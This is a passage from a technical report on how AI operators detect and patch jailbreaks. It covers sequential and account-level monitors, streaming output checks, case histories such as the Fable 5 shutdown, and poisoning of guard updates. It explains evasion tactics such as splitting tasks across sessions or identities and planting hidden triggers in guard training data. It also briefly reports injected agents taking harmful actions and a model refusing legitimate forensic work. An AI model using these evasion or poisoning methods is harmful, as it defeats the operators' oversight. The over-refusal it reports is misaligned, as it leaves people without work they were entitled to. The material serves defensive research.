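Only the first two let both sides move repeatedly. In the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, the defense could even change during an attack run, though it learns nothing from a successful attack. As the attack went on, the main model's answers stayed closer to typical refusals than to harmful answers, but with a fixed rewriter they gradually became less like refusals.

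The streams run by Le and colleagues are therefore the best evidence that a learning defense can hold off an adapting attacker, and the results are encouraging. But their attackers adapted to the agent's answers, not to how SED learns. An attacker who knew that SED writes a rule only when its judge flags an answer as harmful could look for harmful answers that the judge wouldn't flag. SED would then write no rule, so the attacker could use the same trick again. An attacker could also save a new trick for their most important goal, since SED can't learn from a trick until it has been used.

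Companies that update live defenses face a longer version of this contest, but without a controlled comparison. Sangfor's guard went through six rounds of updates, and Ming and colleagues report that the system shipped fixes for 14 of 15 new threats in two months without a person having to take over. In each round, the current guard's mistakes help determine the next training set. If it tends to block harmless requests written in a new style, for example, the new data concentrates on that error. This should help keep repeated updates from making the guard steadily stricter. The 14 fixes show that an operator can keep responding to new threats, but not how long the attackers then needed to find another way in.

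## Can a monitor react before an attack run ends?

Sangfor needs most of a day to update its guard, and SED adds a rule only after a run is over. An attack run may last a few minutes, so neither can stop the run that revealed the attack. To react in time, a defense needs something it can change instantly, such as a running score for the conversation or account.

### Adding up weak evidence

One flagged request is weak evidence of an attack, because guards also flag harmless requests. Several flags close together are stronger evidence. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to combine such evidence as it arrives and decide when to act on it. His *sequential probability ratio test* can compare two explanations for the requests, an attacker and an ordinary user. For each new result, the test divides the probability of seeing it from an attacker by the probability of seeing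 it from an ordinary user, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a guard flags 30% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's. A flag adds ln(0.30/0.01) = 3.40 to the score. An unflagged request is slightly more typical of an ordinary user, so it changes the score by ln(0.70/0.99) = −0.35. If the operator will accept false alarms for 0.01% of ordinary users and miss 10% of attackers, Wald's formula gives an alarm threshold of ln(0.90/0.0001) = 9.1.

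The attacker's score rises by 0.78 per request on average and reaches the threshold of 9.1 after an average of between 13 and 14 requests. Dividing 9.1 by 0.78 gives a lower estimate, about 12, because it ignores that the last flag usually carries the score past the threshold. An ordinary user's score falls by about 0.31 per request.

This test will stop a long search but usually miss a short one. The chance that an attacker has set off the alarm is 3% after three requests, 39% after ten and 81% after 20. Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses hundreds of thousands of queries, so such a monitor would have plenty of time to react, but a three-round run like those in the tests by Le and colleagues would usually end before the alarm went off.

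A different formula wouldn't help much, since Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But a better guard that flagged 60% of the attacker's requests would lower the average to about five observations.

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, but real ones aren't. An attacker rewrites each refused request, so flags may become rarer as the search goes on. Harmless users often ask several questions about one subject, so one false flag makes another more likely, and three in a row set off the alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a related test that controls false alarms without assuming independence. That test still requires that the chance of a false flag never exceed the assumed rate, whatever has happened before, and a series of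 similar questions can break that condition.

Ordinary users also differ in how often they trigger flags. With these weights, the score tends to rise for anyone flagged on more than about 9% of their requests. A security engineer who asks about malware all day could easily exceed that rate, and would eventually set off the alarm.

Wald's test also has a lower threshold, here −2.3, at which it classifies the user as ordinary and stops. Seven unflagged requests in a row are enough to reach it. But a chatbot operator has to keep watching, because an attack might begin with the eighth request. A common solution is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds and subtracts in the same way, but the score never falls below zero, so a long harmless history can't offset a later attack.

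If requests are independent, CUSUM with a threshold of 9.1 would raise at most one false alarm per 9,000 harmless requests on average. A service with a million harmless requests a day would average up to 111 false alarms daily.

### What to do as the score rises

A monitor can respond to an alarm without banning the user. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a system that blocks a response when the company's filters flag it as unsafe, then starts an automated review. People review the case when needed, and OpenAI may suspend the account.

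An operator can set lower thresholds for milder responses. The mildest is to send the user's next requests through a slower, more careful check. An honest user would notice only a short wait, so a single flag could be enough to trigger this check. In the worked example, 51% of attackers would trigger at least one flag in their first two requests and so face the careful check on their third. Only 3% would set off the full alarm by then.

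Slowing the service down can extend a search from days to months if it takes hundreds of thousands of queries, but it barely delays an attacker who needs only three queries.

Human reviewers can consider context that a score leaves out, but a run will often end before anyone looks at it, so the operator has to decide what the user may do in the meantime. Suspending the account ends the run there, but it does more harm than any other response when the alarm is false.

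### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers built monitors of this kind for image classifiers before applying the idea to language models. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can send it thousands of nearly identical images and use the answers to find a small change that fools it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this search with a *stateful* defense, which remembers earlier queries and flags a new one that is too similar to them.

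*Blacklight* (2020) reduced the computation needed for the comparison by storing a short fingerprint of each image. It often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack needed several thousand to succeed. Its developers tried several ways of evading it and reported that it resisted them well.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that adaptive attacks could still defeat these detectors, as happened with jailbreak defenses. An operator can respond by lowering the similarity needed to flag images, but then more harmless images will match by chance. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how much such a defense can detect and showed how detection trades off against false positives.

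The same idea applies to text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for users who submit many near-duplicates of requests the system has already refused. This is a strong sign that someone is searching for a jailbreak, although honest people also rephrase refused questions. A text monitor has to compare meaning as well as wording, because two requests can ask for the same thing in different words.

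### Scoring a whole conversation

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that look harmless one at a time. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) measured how much reading the earlier messages helps a detector. When the detector judged each message alone, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it read all the user's messages so far, those figures fell to 22% and 4.2%. The added context mostly reduced false alarms, but 22% is still too many harmless conversations for a company to interrupt.

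*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to raise the alarm before the model complies with an attack. Its monitor uses a small language model's activations to give each turn a risk score, then adds up the scores with CUSUM. If the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, a small neural network simulates the next three turns, once with attack-like messages and once with harmless ones. The monitor raises an early alarm if the two simulations differ greatly, which suggests that the model is close to complying.

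On three benchmarks, the monitor's alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five guards that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, only after the model had complied. A warning one turn ahead is enough to prevent the harmful answer. But the benchmark conversations were fixed, so no attacker was trying to keep the monitor's score low.

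CUSUM works only if harmful turns score higher on average than harmless ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports a test where this condition failed, using four-turn attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. CUSUM caught 12.1% of successful jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 15.1%, so its alarms were no better than random. Four turns also leave little time to gather evidence. Even in the worked example, where the guard does give a useful signal, only 8% of attackers would set off the alarm within four requests.

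An alarm can also come too early. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when an AI agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one simulated task, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and closes at message 68, when it sends off stolen data. An alarm at message 1 would have no evidence behind it, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

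Each monitor was allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%. When users had split a harmful goal into steps, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the tasks. But the first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of tasks, mainly because the monitors reacted too early. The best monitor, which judged what the agent was doing, did much better on prompt injections, placing its first flag in the window 95% of the time. A similar monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation did barely better than chance on injections.

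Early flags on real attacks are less of a problem if the response is mild, such as a stricter check, which still protects the operator and has little downside. Pramod and colleagues also found that most monitors flagged 28% to 48% of tasks in which the agent refused the harmful step at once. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. But if an operator keeps a running score for someone who tries again after every refusal, each refused attempt is useful evidence to include.

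### Following an account

An attacker can start a new conversation after each failure, which resets any score tied to the conversation. A monitor that tracks the account keeps the evidence from earlier conversations.

The simplest version rereads the user's most recent requests, so it can miss suspicious ones that are followed by enough harmless ones. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from an account's history and had a language model judge the user from those. They measured how often a monitor ranks a random harmful user above a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. With a large model as the judge, this rose from 71% for judging requests one at a time to 86% for judging the user. With a smaller model trained for the job, it rose only from 76% to 79%. Attackers could still raise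 the false positive rate by mixing their harmful requests with many harmless ones.

*Magnet* (2026) describes a way to make dilution less useful. After each session, a language model compares the assistant's answers with a list of capabilities that experts think particular attacks require. The monitor combines the results across sessions and might report that a user now has four of the six capabilities an attack requires. Harmless requests don't lower that count. However, the method depends on experts having thought of the attack, and an honest programmer could collect several of the same capabilities over a year of ordinary work.

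All these monitors become weaker when an attacker spreads activity across identities the operator can't link, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

### Examining traffic in batches

An operator can also look for patterns across all its users, but simply rereading everyone's latest requests works badly. *TwinGate* (2026) tested such a monitor on mixed traffic and found a false positive rate above 10%.

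In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and software clusters it with requests of similar meaning from other accounts. When a cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the current request. Few requests reach this step, so the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

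The monitor was tested on simulated hacking campaigns hidden in ordinary traffic. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation judged alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
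| 100 | Each conversation judged alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1.47% would also mean interrupting 14,700 of them.

Detection was also slow in some cases, so an attacker could still do a great deal before the monitor reacted. At a more sensitive setting, with a false positive rate of 4.3%, the 99th-percentile delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the monitor that judged conversations separately. Both figures count a missed campaign at its full length.

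Six people with full access to the monitor then spent two months attacking successive versions. They found that varying the vocabulary of related requests could scatter them over several clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems, but say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

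The exercise also showed that the monitor helps against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same attack in different sessions. This reuse partly makes up for the fact that running scores work poorly against short runs. Someone who pastes in a shared jailbreak may need only one request, but that request can land in a cluster that looks suspicious because of earlier attacks.

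### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Even a fast monitor is too late if the user has already read the answer. Sun and colleagues point out that an operator that wants to check the text must either hold it back or show words that it can't take back by blocking the answer later.

If a model writes 20 words a second, holding back a 600-word answer until it is complete makes the user wait 30 seconds, while holding back one 20-word sentence at a time adds a one-second delay plus the time for the check. *SentGuard* (2026) checks answers sentence by sentence and detected unsafe ones earlier than guards that checked individual words or whole responses. It also wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers.

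The more often a guard checks an answer, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.25% chance of a false alarm, a guard that checked 30 sentences would interrupt about 7% of safe answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a sequential test that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole answer, however many checks the guard makes. To keep that chance at 1%, the guard must wait until the combined evidence favors a problem by 100 to 1, so it may let through more of a harmful answer before it reacts.

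*FreoStream* (2026) notes that a guard that checks an answer as it is being written also has to judge each sentence without knowing what comes next. A chemistry answer might begin with an alarming phrase and go on to give safety advice. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared streaming guards with human judgments of where unsafe content began in 300 answers. Two existing guards often cut answers off before anything unsafe appeared, which suggests they were reacting to keywords.

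Late blocks seem to be less common, at least in one well-defended system. For each answer that their output classifier blocked, Sharma and colleagues had a language model judge whether the text visible before the block was already harmful. It was harmful in only 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, although an attacker may be able to piece together several such fragments.

To reduce overhead, *PGuard* (2026) uses two stages, like Anthropic's production classifiers. It uses the main model's activations to score each piece of text, and can send only flagged content to a separate model that reasons about it. For flagged content, the operator still has to choose between making the user wait and showing text before the separate model has finished.

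## How long does a real response take, and when is that soon enough?

An attack that gets past every live check keeps working until someone notices it and releases a fix. Developers have published a few figures on how long fixes take, but almost nothing on how long they take to notice an attack.

### Promised and measured times

The fullest account is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers Constitutional Classifiers and the company's other defenses against weapons misuse. Anthropic expects it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness might require a new kind of defense, which would take weeks to months. The timing also depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, and how much the fix would bother ordinary users.

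Anthropic has measured part of this process. It took about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack an earlier system, split them by date, and trained a classifier on variants of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours. At that pace, a company could produce roughly ten updates a day, which is CAITLYN's default limit. But putting a classifier into production could take days more, so most of the promised one to ten days is probably spent on work other than training.

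Splitting the prompts by date makes the test fairly realistic, because a real operator also has only past attacks to learn from. However, the people who wrote the newer prompts never got to probe the new classifier. The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, though Anthropic thinks more harmless biology in the training data would help.

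These times start when Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, whereas response latency starts when the attack first works. To learn of jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets. No company appears to have published how long such searches take to find a new jailbreak. The nearest figure is a design goal from OpenAI, which built a monitor to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). That monitor watches for dangerous behavior by OpenAI's own models, and the 30 minutes don't include the time before detection.

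Anthropic also pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. In a public contest on an earlier classifier, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight. Those four each took at least 33 hours and averaged 50, so Anthropic calculates that the top bounty pays about $520 an hour. That gives people who find a jailbreak a good reason to report it instead of posting it, unless someone else pays more.

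From all this, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would exist for at most one day in every five to ten. By the L/(L + A) formula, that requires a gap of at least four to nine days between each fix and the next public jailbreak if fixes take one day, or 40 to 90 days if they take ten. Fifty hours of searching is about six working days, so the forecast looks reasonable for one-day fixes and optimistic for ten-day ones. It could still hold with slow fixes if most people who find jailbreaks take the bounty and publish nothing.

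### Patching a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 23, 2025, within days of the browser's launch, people were demonstrating prompt injections against it on social media. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

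Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described part of its process. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding attacks that succeeded. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator, get back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should find some vulnerabilities before they do.

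In one attack OpenAI found, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the user's inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO. OpenAI then trained the agent against newly found attacks and shipped the new version to all Atlas users.

When a developer fixes an attack before anyone uses it, the response latency is effectively zero. But OpenAI didn't say when it found the attacks, finished the training or started the rollout. The 60 days between Fortune's article and OpenAI's post don't measure response latency, because the update addressed attacks that OpenAI had found itself. Whether the update also stopped the October attacks is unknown.

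### The Fable 5 shutdown

The 2026 case with the best-documented dates began on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed in a post to have broken Fable 5's restrictions. The method used several AI agents and supposedly extracted useful information on subjects including hacking and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak.

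Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on June 12, at 5:21 pm, to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

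Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that such a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model, and that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop nearly all new releases. It later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government's side is harder to judge because, by Anthropic's account, the order gave no specifics.

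0DIN, which tests models against a catalog of known attacks, attributes the shutdown to Pliny's jailbreak, while Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon report. Anthropic's account is more credible because the company reviewed the evidence with the government.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after the Commerce Department reviewed national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

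The fix therefore reached users 22 days after launch, but the public could have used the technique on Fable 5 for only the first three of those days. Taking a model offline is the fastest fix and by far the most disruptive. The other 19 days don't show how quickly Anthropic can retrain a classifier, because they include the government's review, and the classifier may have been ready well before the review ended.

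The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 hands these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic seems to take longer to correct this kind of error. It launched Fable 5 with very cautious biology safeguards, and 59 days later, on August 7, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related handoffs by about 85%. That was a different set of safeguards and nobody had declared an emergency, which may be why the change took so long.

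False alarms can slow down other people's responses to attacks. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The company's usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work when it tried to investigate. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and the switch delayed its response.

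The 99% figure also covers only one technique, so it doesn't measure how many others work. 0DIN had found 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the shutdown ended its testing, compared with 130 for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 probably has more than 11, since the testing was incomplete. It is unknown whether the July classifier stops any of the 11.

The table compares these cases with the universal hacking jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 before its launch. Penligent reports that those jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They would therefore have been valuable to a real attacker.

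| Case | First success | Disclosure | Fix live | Later bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, public demonstrations | By October 23, 2025 | By October 23, 2025, on social media | Unknown | Unknown |
| Atlas, attacks OpenAI found | Unknown | December 22, 2025 | By December 22, 2025 | Unknown |
| Fable 5, Pliny's claim | June 2026, disputed by Anthropic | Shortly after launch, on X | Unknown | Unknown |
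| Fable 5, Amazon's technique | By June 12, 2026 | To the government by June 12 | July 1; model offline from June 12 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6, AISI's jailbreaks | Before launch | To OpenAI, before launch | Before launch | AISI expected similar ones |

The dispute over Amazon's technique was largely about how serious it was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works on more kinds of task, needs less skill to use, or is easier to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both measures should get work started sooner,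 but neither sets a deadline for finishing it.

### Prompt logs from real attackers

In most experiments, attackers keep rewriting a blocked request until it works, but many real attackers may not need to. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompt logs from hackers who were using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Biasini works for Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, which got the logs because the hackers had accidentally exposed them online.

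The hackers wrote malware, searched for vulnerabilities and, in one case, built a chatbot to swindle cryptocurrency owners. Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection" and saw no sophisticated encoding or evasion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, the hackers broke their projects into pieces small enough that no single request looked harmful. This tactic worked across models and platforms.

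Rapid response would do little about that, because a harmless programmer might send any one of the requests, so there may be no message that a guard classifier could reasonably block. A monitor that combines evidence from many sessions has a better chance, but Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some of the hackers appeared to be using stolen business accounts and access keys. A score tied to such an account mixes the thief's requests with those of a legitimate customer, and suspending the account cuts off the customer too.

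The sample probably makes hackers look less skilled than they are, because it comes from people careless enough to leave their chat logs open on the internet. A group with a valuable private jailbreak would presumably protect it more carefully. The logs also concern hacking, which is harder to guard against than biological misuse.

Some criminals do depend on jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. A fast fix should hurt this kind of business more than the hackers in the Talos logs, because blocking one jailbreak could disable the product for every customer. But having paying customers also gives the seller a strong reason to find another jailbreak.

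Attacks run by AI agents don't seem to require new techniques either. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked campaigns in which agents broke into systems with standard hacking tools. The agents left distinctive traces that the victims' own security teams can look for, even when the AI developer notices nothing.

### How ordinary software compares

Ordinary software has another source of delay, because a fix doesn't protect users until someone installs it. On July 25, 2026, three security researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used one to reach the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that the attack started with a flaw in image-decoding software used by OpenAI's community forum. Part of the problem was that an existing security fix had not been "backported"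 (adapted for an older version of the program) in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

Publishing a software fix can also help attackers. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a public vulnerability report or the patch itself. Everyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger.

A company that runs its own AI model mostly avoids both problems. It can update the guard for every user at once, and attackers see only that an old trick has stopped working. But a software patch can often remove a flaw completely without affecting anything else, while a retrained classifier may still miss a few versions of the attack. Retraining also changes the classifier's decisions on many other inputs, so it may block harmless requests that used to get through.

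### One answer or thirty days of help

The time an operator has to respond depends on how long an attacker needs to use the model. Anthropic's safeguards report assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon.

Suppose a public jailbreak works one day in every ten, the better end of Anthropic's forecast, and a weapons project needs the model's help on 30 different days. Someone who relies on public jailbreaks would need about 300 days, with many chances to give up or get caught. But someone who needs only one answer would wait nine days at most.

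The weak point in this argument is that an attacker might not have to spread the questions out. Anthropic acknowledges that a person might get a detailed plan in one short session and carry it out over months without further help, and it is not confident about how likely that is. Its contest offers some reassurance, because even people who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last. At that pace, getting eight answers would take a full day of access without sleep. The contestants also had a grader to tell them how complete their answers were, which a real attacker would lack. But that contest was in early 2025, and newer jailbreaks can do more in a day if they keep working through long tasks, as AISI's did on GPT-5.6.

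When Anthropic activated these protections, it said they were not meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to keep people from extracting single, commonly available facts. That limit makes sense for facts anyone can look up, but it would be a serious gap if a single answer were both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

In hacking, for example, if a jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the attacker still knows about the flaw after the developer blocks the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale therefore allows a higher severity rating for a jailbreak that produces even one such discovery. The rating also depends on when the discovery is made. In the scale's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that reveals it today scores zero, because every scanner already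 detects it.

A single successful prompt injection is usually enough to do the harm. An agent that has forwarded someone's tax documents can't get them back, and a fix an hour later protects only later users. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. The company also recommends that users keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. Both precautions limit the damage from attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

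To respond quickly, a developer also has to know about the attack. A group could keep a universal jailbreak secret for months or sell it to a few buyers. Anthropic considers this unlikely to help a weapons project, since the group would have to find the jailbreak well before the bounty hunters and hobbyists also looking for it. That argument works if there are only a few jailbreaks to find, or if fixing one usually blocks the others. If there are many and each needs its own fix, the hobbyists may report a dozen without finding the secret one. 0DIN's count of 11 for Fable 5 suggests there may be many narrow jailbreaks, but it is little evidence about universal ones.

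### Models on other people's computers

None of these response times apply to a model whose weights people have downloaded. The weights are a file that people can run without contacting the developer. The developer can publish a safer version but can't delete or change the old copies, and someone who wants harmful help has good reason to keep one.

Bianco argues that attackers mostly don't need to remove a model's trained refusals, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. After AI companies banned some state-sponsored hackers, the hackers moved their work to models they ran themselves. A quick fix on a hosted model therefore denies attackers only the abilities that the best downloadable model lacks. Bianco thinks downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, fast fixes matter most for the few abilities that only the strongest hosted models have.

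Prompt injection is different because the person running the model is the victim and wants the fix. A developer that trains a downloadable model to resist a new injection can expect many honest users to switch to the new version. But they have to hear about it and install it, and a company that has fine-tuned its own copy may first have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version.

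## How can attackers corrupt the defender's updates, and how can updates be checked?

Attackers write some of the traffic that an online defense learns from. Rapid response trains a guard on their jailbreaks, and SED turns their successful attacks into rules. An attacker who knows this can choose examples to influence what the defense learns. Spam filters had the same problem twenty years ago, and the early research on them is still a good guide to what can go wrong.

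### Poisoned spam filters

An attacker may poison a filter to make it miss attacks or block harmless messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) drew this distinction for filters that learn which words are typical of spam. A spammer could try to get junk mail delivered, or could train the filter to treat innocent words as signs of spam so that it blocks real mail.

Spammers can benefit from getting real mail blocked, because people switch off a filter that loses their mail, and then all the spam arrives. Some attackers want to block only certain messages. A company bidding for a contract, for example, might want its competitors' bids to end up in the spam folder.

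In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested broad and narrow attacks of this kind on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker could only send email, which the filter always learned from as spam. These labels were correct, and the damage came from the ordinary words in the messages. When the attacker had written 101 of 10,000 training messages, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by using it. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the mail, they held over six times as much text as all the rest. A well-informed attacker who targeted one expected message kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

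Nelson and colleagues also tried training the filter with and without each new message to see whether the message increased its errors on known mail. This check caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't identify messages from the narrow attack, because the email they were meant to block hadn't arrived yet and so wasn't in the known mail used for testing.

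### A limit on the damage

Other online defenses learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple version. The detector represents each web request as a list of numbers, keeps an average of recent requests, and raises an alarm when a new request is farther from that average than a set radius. An attacker can get a particular attack through by first sending requests that lie just inside the radius on the attack's side. The detector accepts each one as normal, which moves the average toward the attack.

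How far it can creep depends on the attacker's share of the traffic, ν. Each of the attacker's requests pulls the average toward the attack with a force of one radius. Each harmless request pulls it back with a force equal to the distance D it has already moved, measured in radii. The two balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can move the average by at most about 11% of the radius, however long they keep trying. The real attacks in the study lay 6% to 18% of a radius outside the boundary, so the attacker needed to control 5% to 15% of the traffic. For one of these attacks, the theoretical threshold was 15.2% of the traffic, and in a simulation the attack worked at 16% and failed at 14%.

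This protection depends on plenty of harmless traffic to pull the average back. A guard that trains on newly found jailbreaks has no harmless traffic on the jailbreak side of its training data, because attackers and testers wrote all the original jailbreaks.

### Eighteen bad jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues tested what such an attacker could do to rapid response. They trained a recent version of Meta's Llama Guard on 6,000 items. Half were harmless conversations, and half were jailbreak variants that a language model had written from 900 observed jailbreaks.

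The attacker could alter only the jailbreaks they submitted and had no access to the harmless conversations or the labels. Each altered jailbreak still had to work, or the operator would have had no reason to collect it.

Eighteen altered jailbreaks were enough to corrupt the defender's update. In a step called proliferation, the defender uses a model to write variants of each jailbreak for training. The attacks used prompt injection to make this model write text that suited the attacker. Each original produced 3.3 variants on average, so the 18 became about 60 training items, or 1% of the total.

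| Attacker's goal | Result with about 1% of training items poisoned |
|---|---|
| Block harmless multiple-choice questions | 100% flagged |
| Block harmless questions about professional law | 98% flagged |
| Block harmless questions that name a chosen AI product | At least 95% flagged |
| Get harmful queries through by adding a hidden signal | 96% missed |

The hidden signal was an innocent-looking phrase or subject that the attacker could later add to a harmful query. With a different signal, the guard missed 87% of harmful queries, while a guard trained on clean data missed 6%. With that same signal, 55% of one type of jailbreak also got through, even though the guard had just trained on that type.

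The damage could be largely confined to one subject. When the researchers targeted five academic subjects in turn, the guard flagged an average of 78% of harmless questions on the chosen subject and 4.7% on the others. If someone poisoned the crossword guard to flag any message about Shakespeare, it would still catch the proofreading trick and let most readers ask for hints, so only readers stuck on a Shakespeare clue would notice a problem.

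A defender who learns from fewer examples may be more vulnerable to poisoning. If the defender has only one jailbreak per strategy, as in the main test by Peng and colleagues, a single poisoned example and its 1,000 variants could corrupt up to a sixth of a 6,000-item training set.

### Two replies to the attack

The operator can screen submitted jailbreaks before using them. Huang and colleagues had a language model inspect each one for signs of injection. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through, and the operator might well notice the other 157. But the miss rate was 24% for the hardest type of attack to detect.

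Removing the injection and keeping the rest of the jailbreak worked badly. The cleaning step deleted the whole text in 35% of the cases the screen caught, and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding everything suspicious is simpler, but then the guard learns nothing from any working jailbreaks in the discarded text. A person could instead write a clean example of the same trick.

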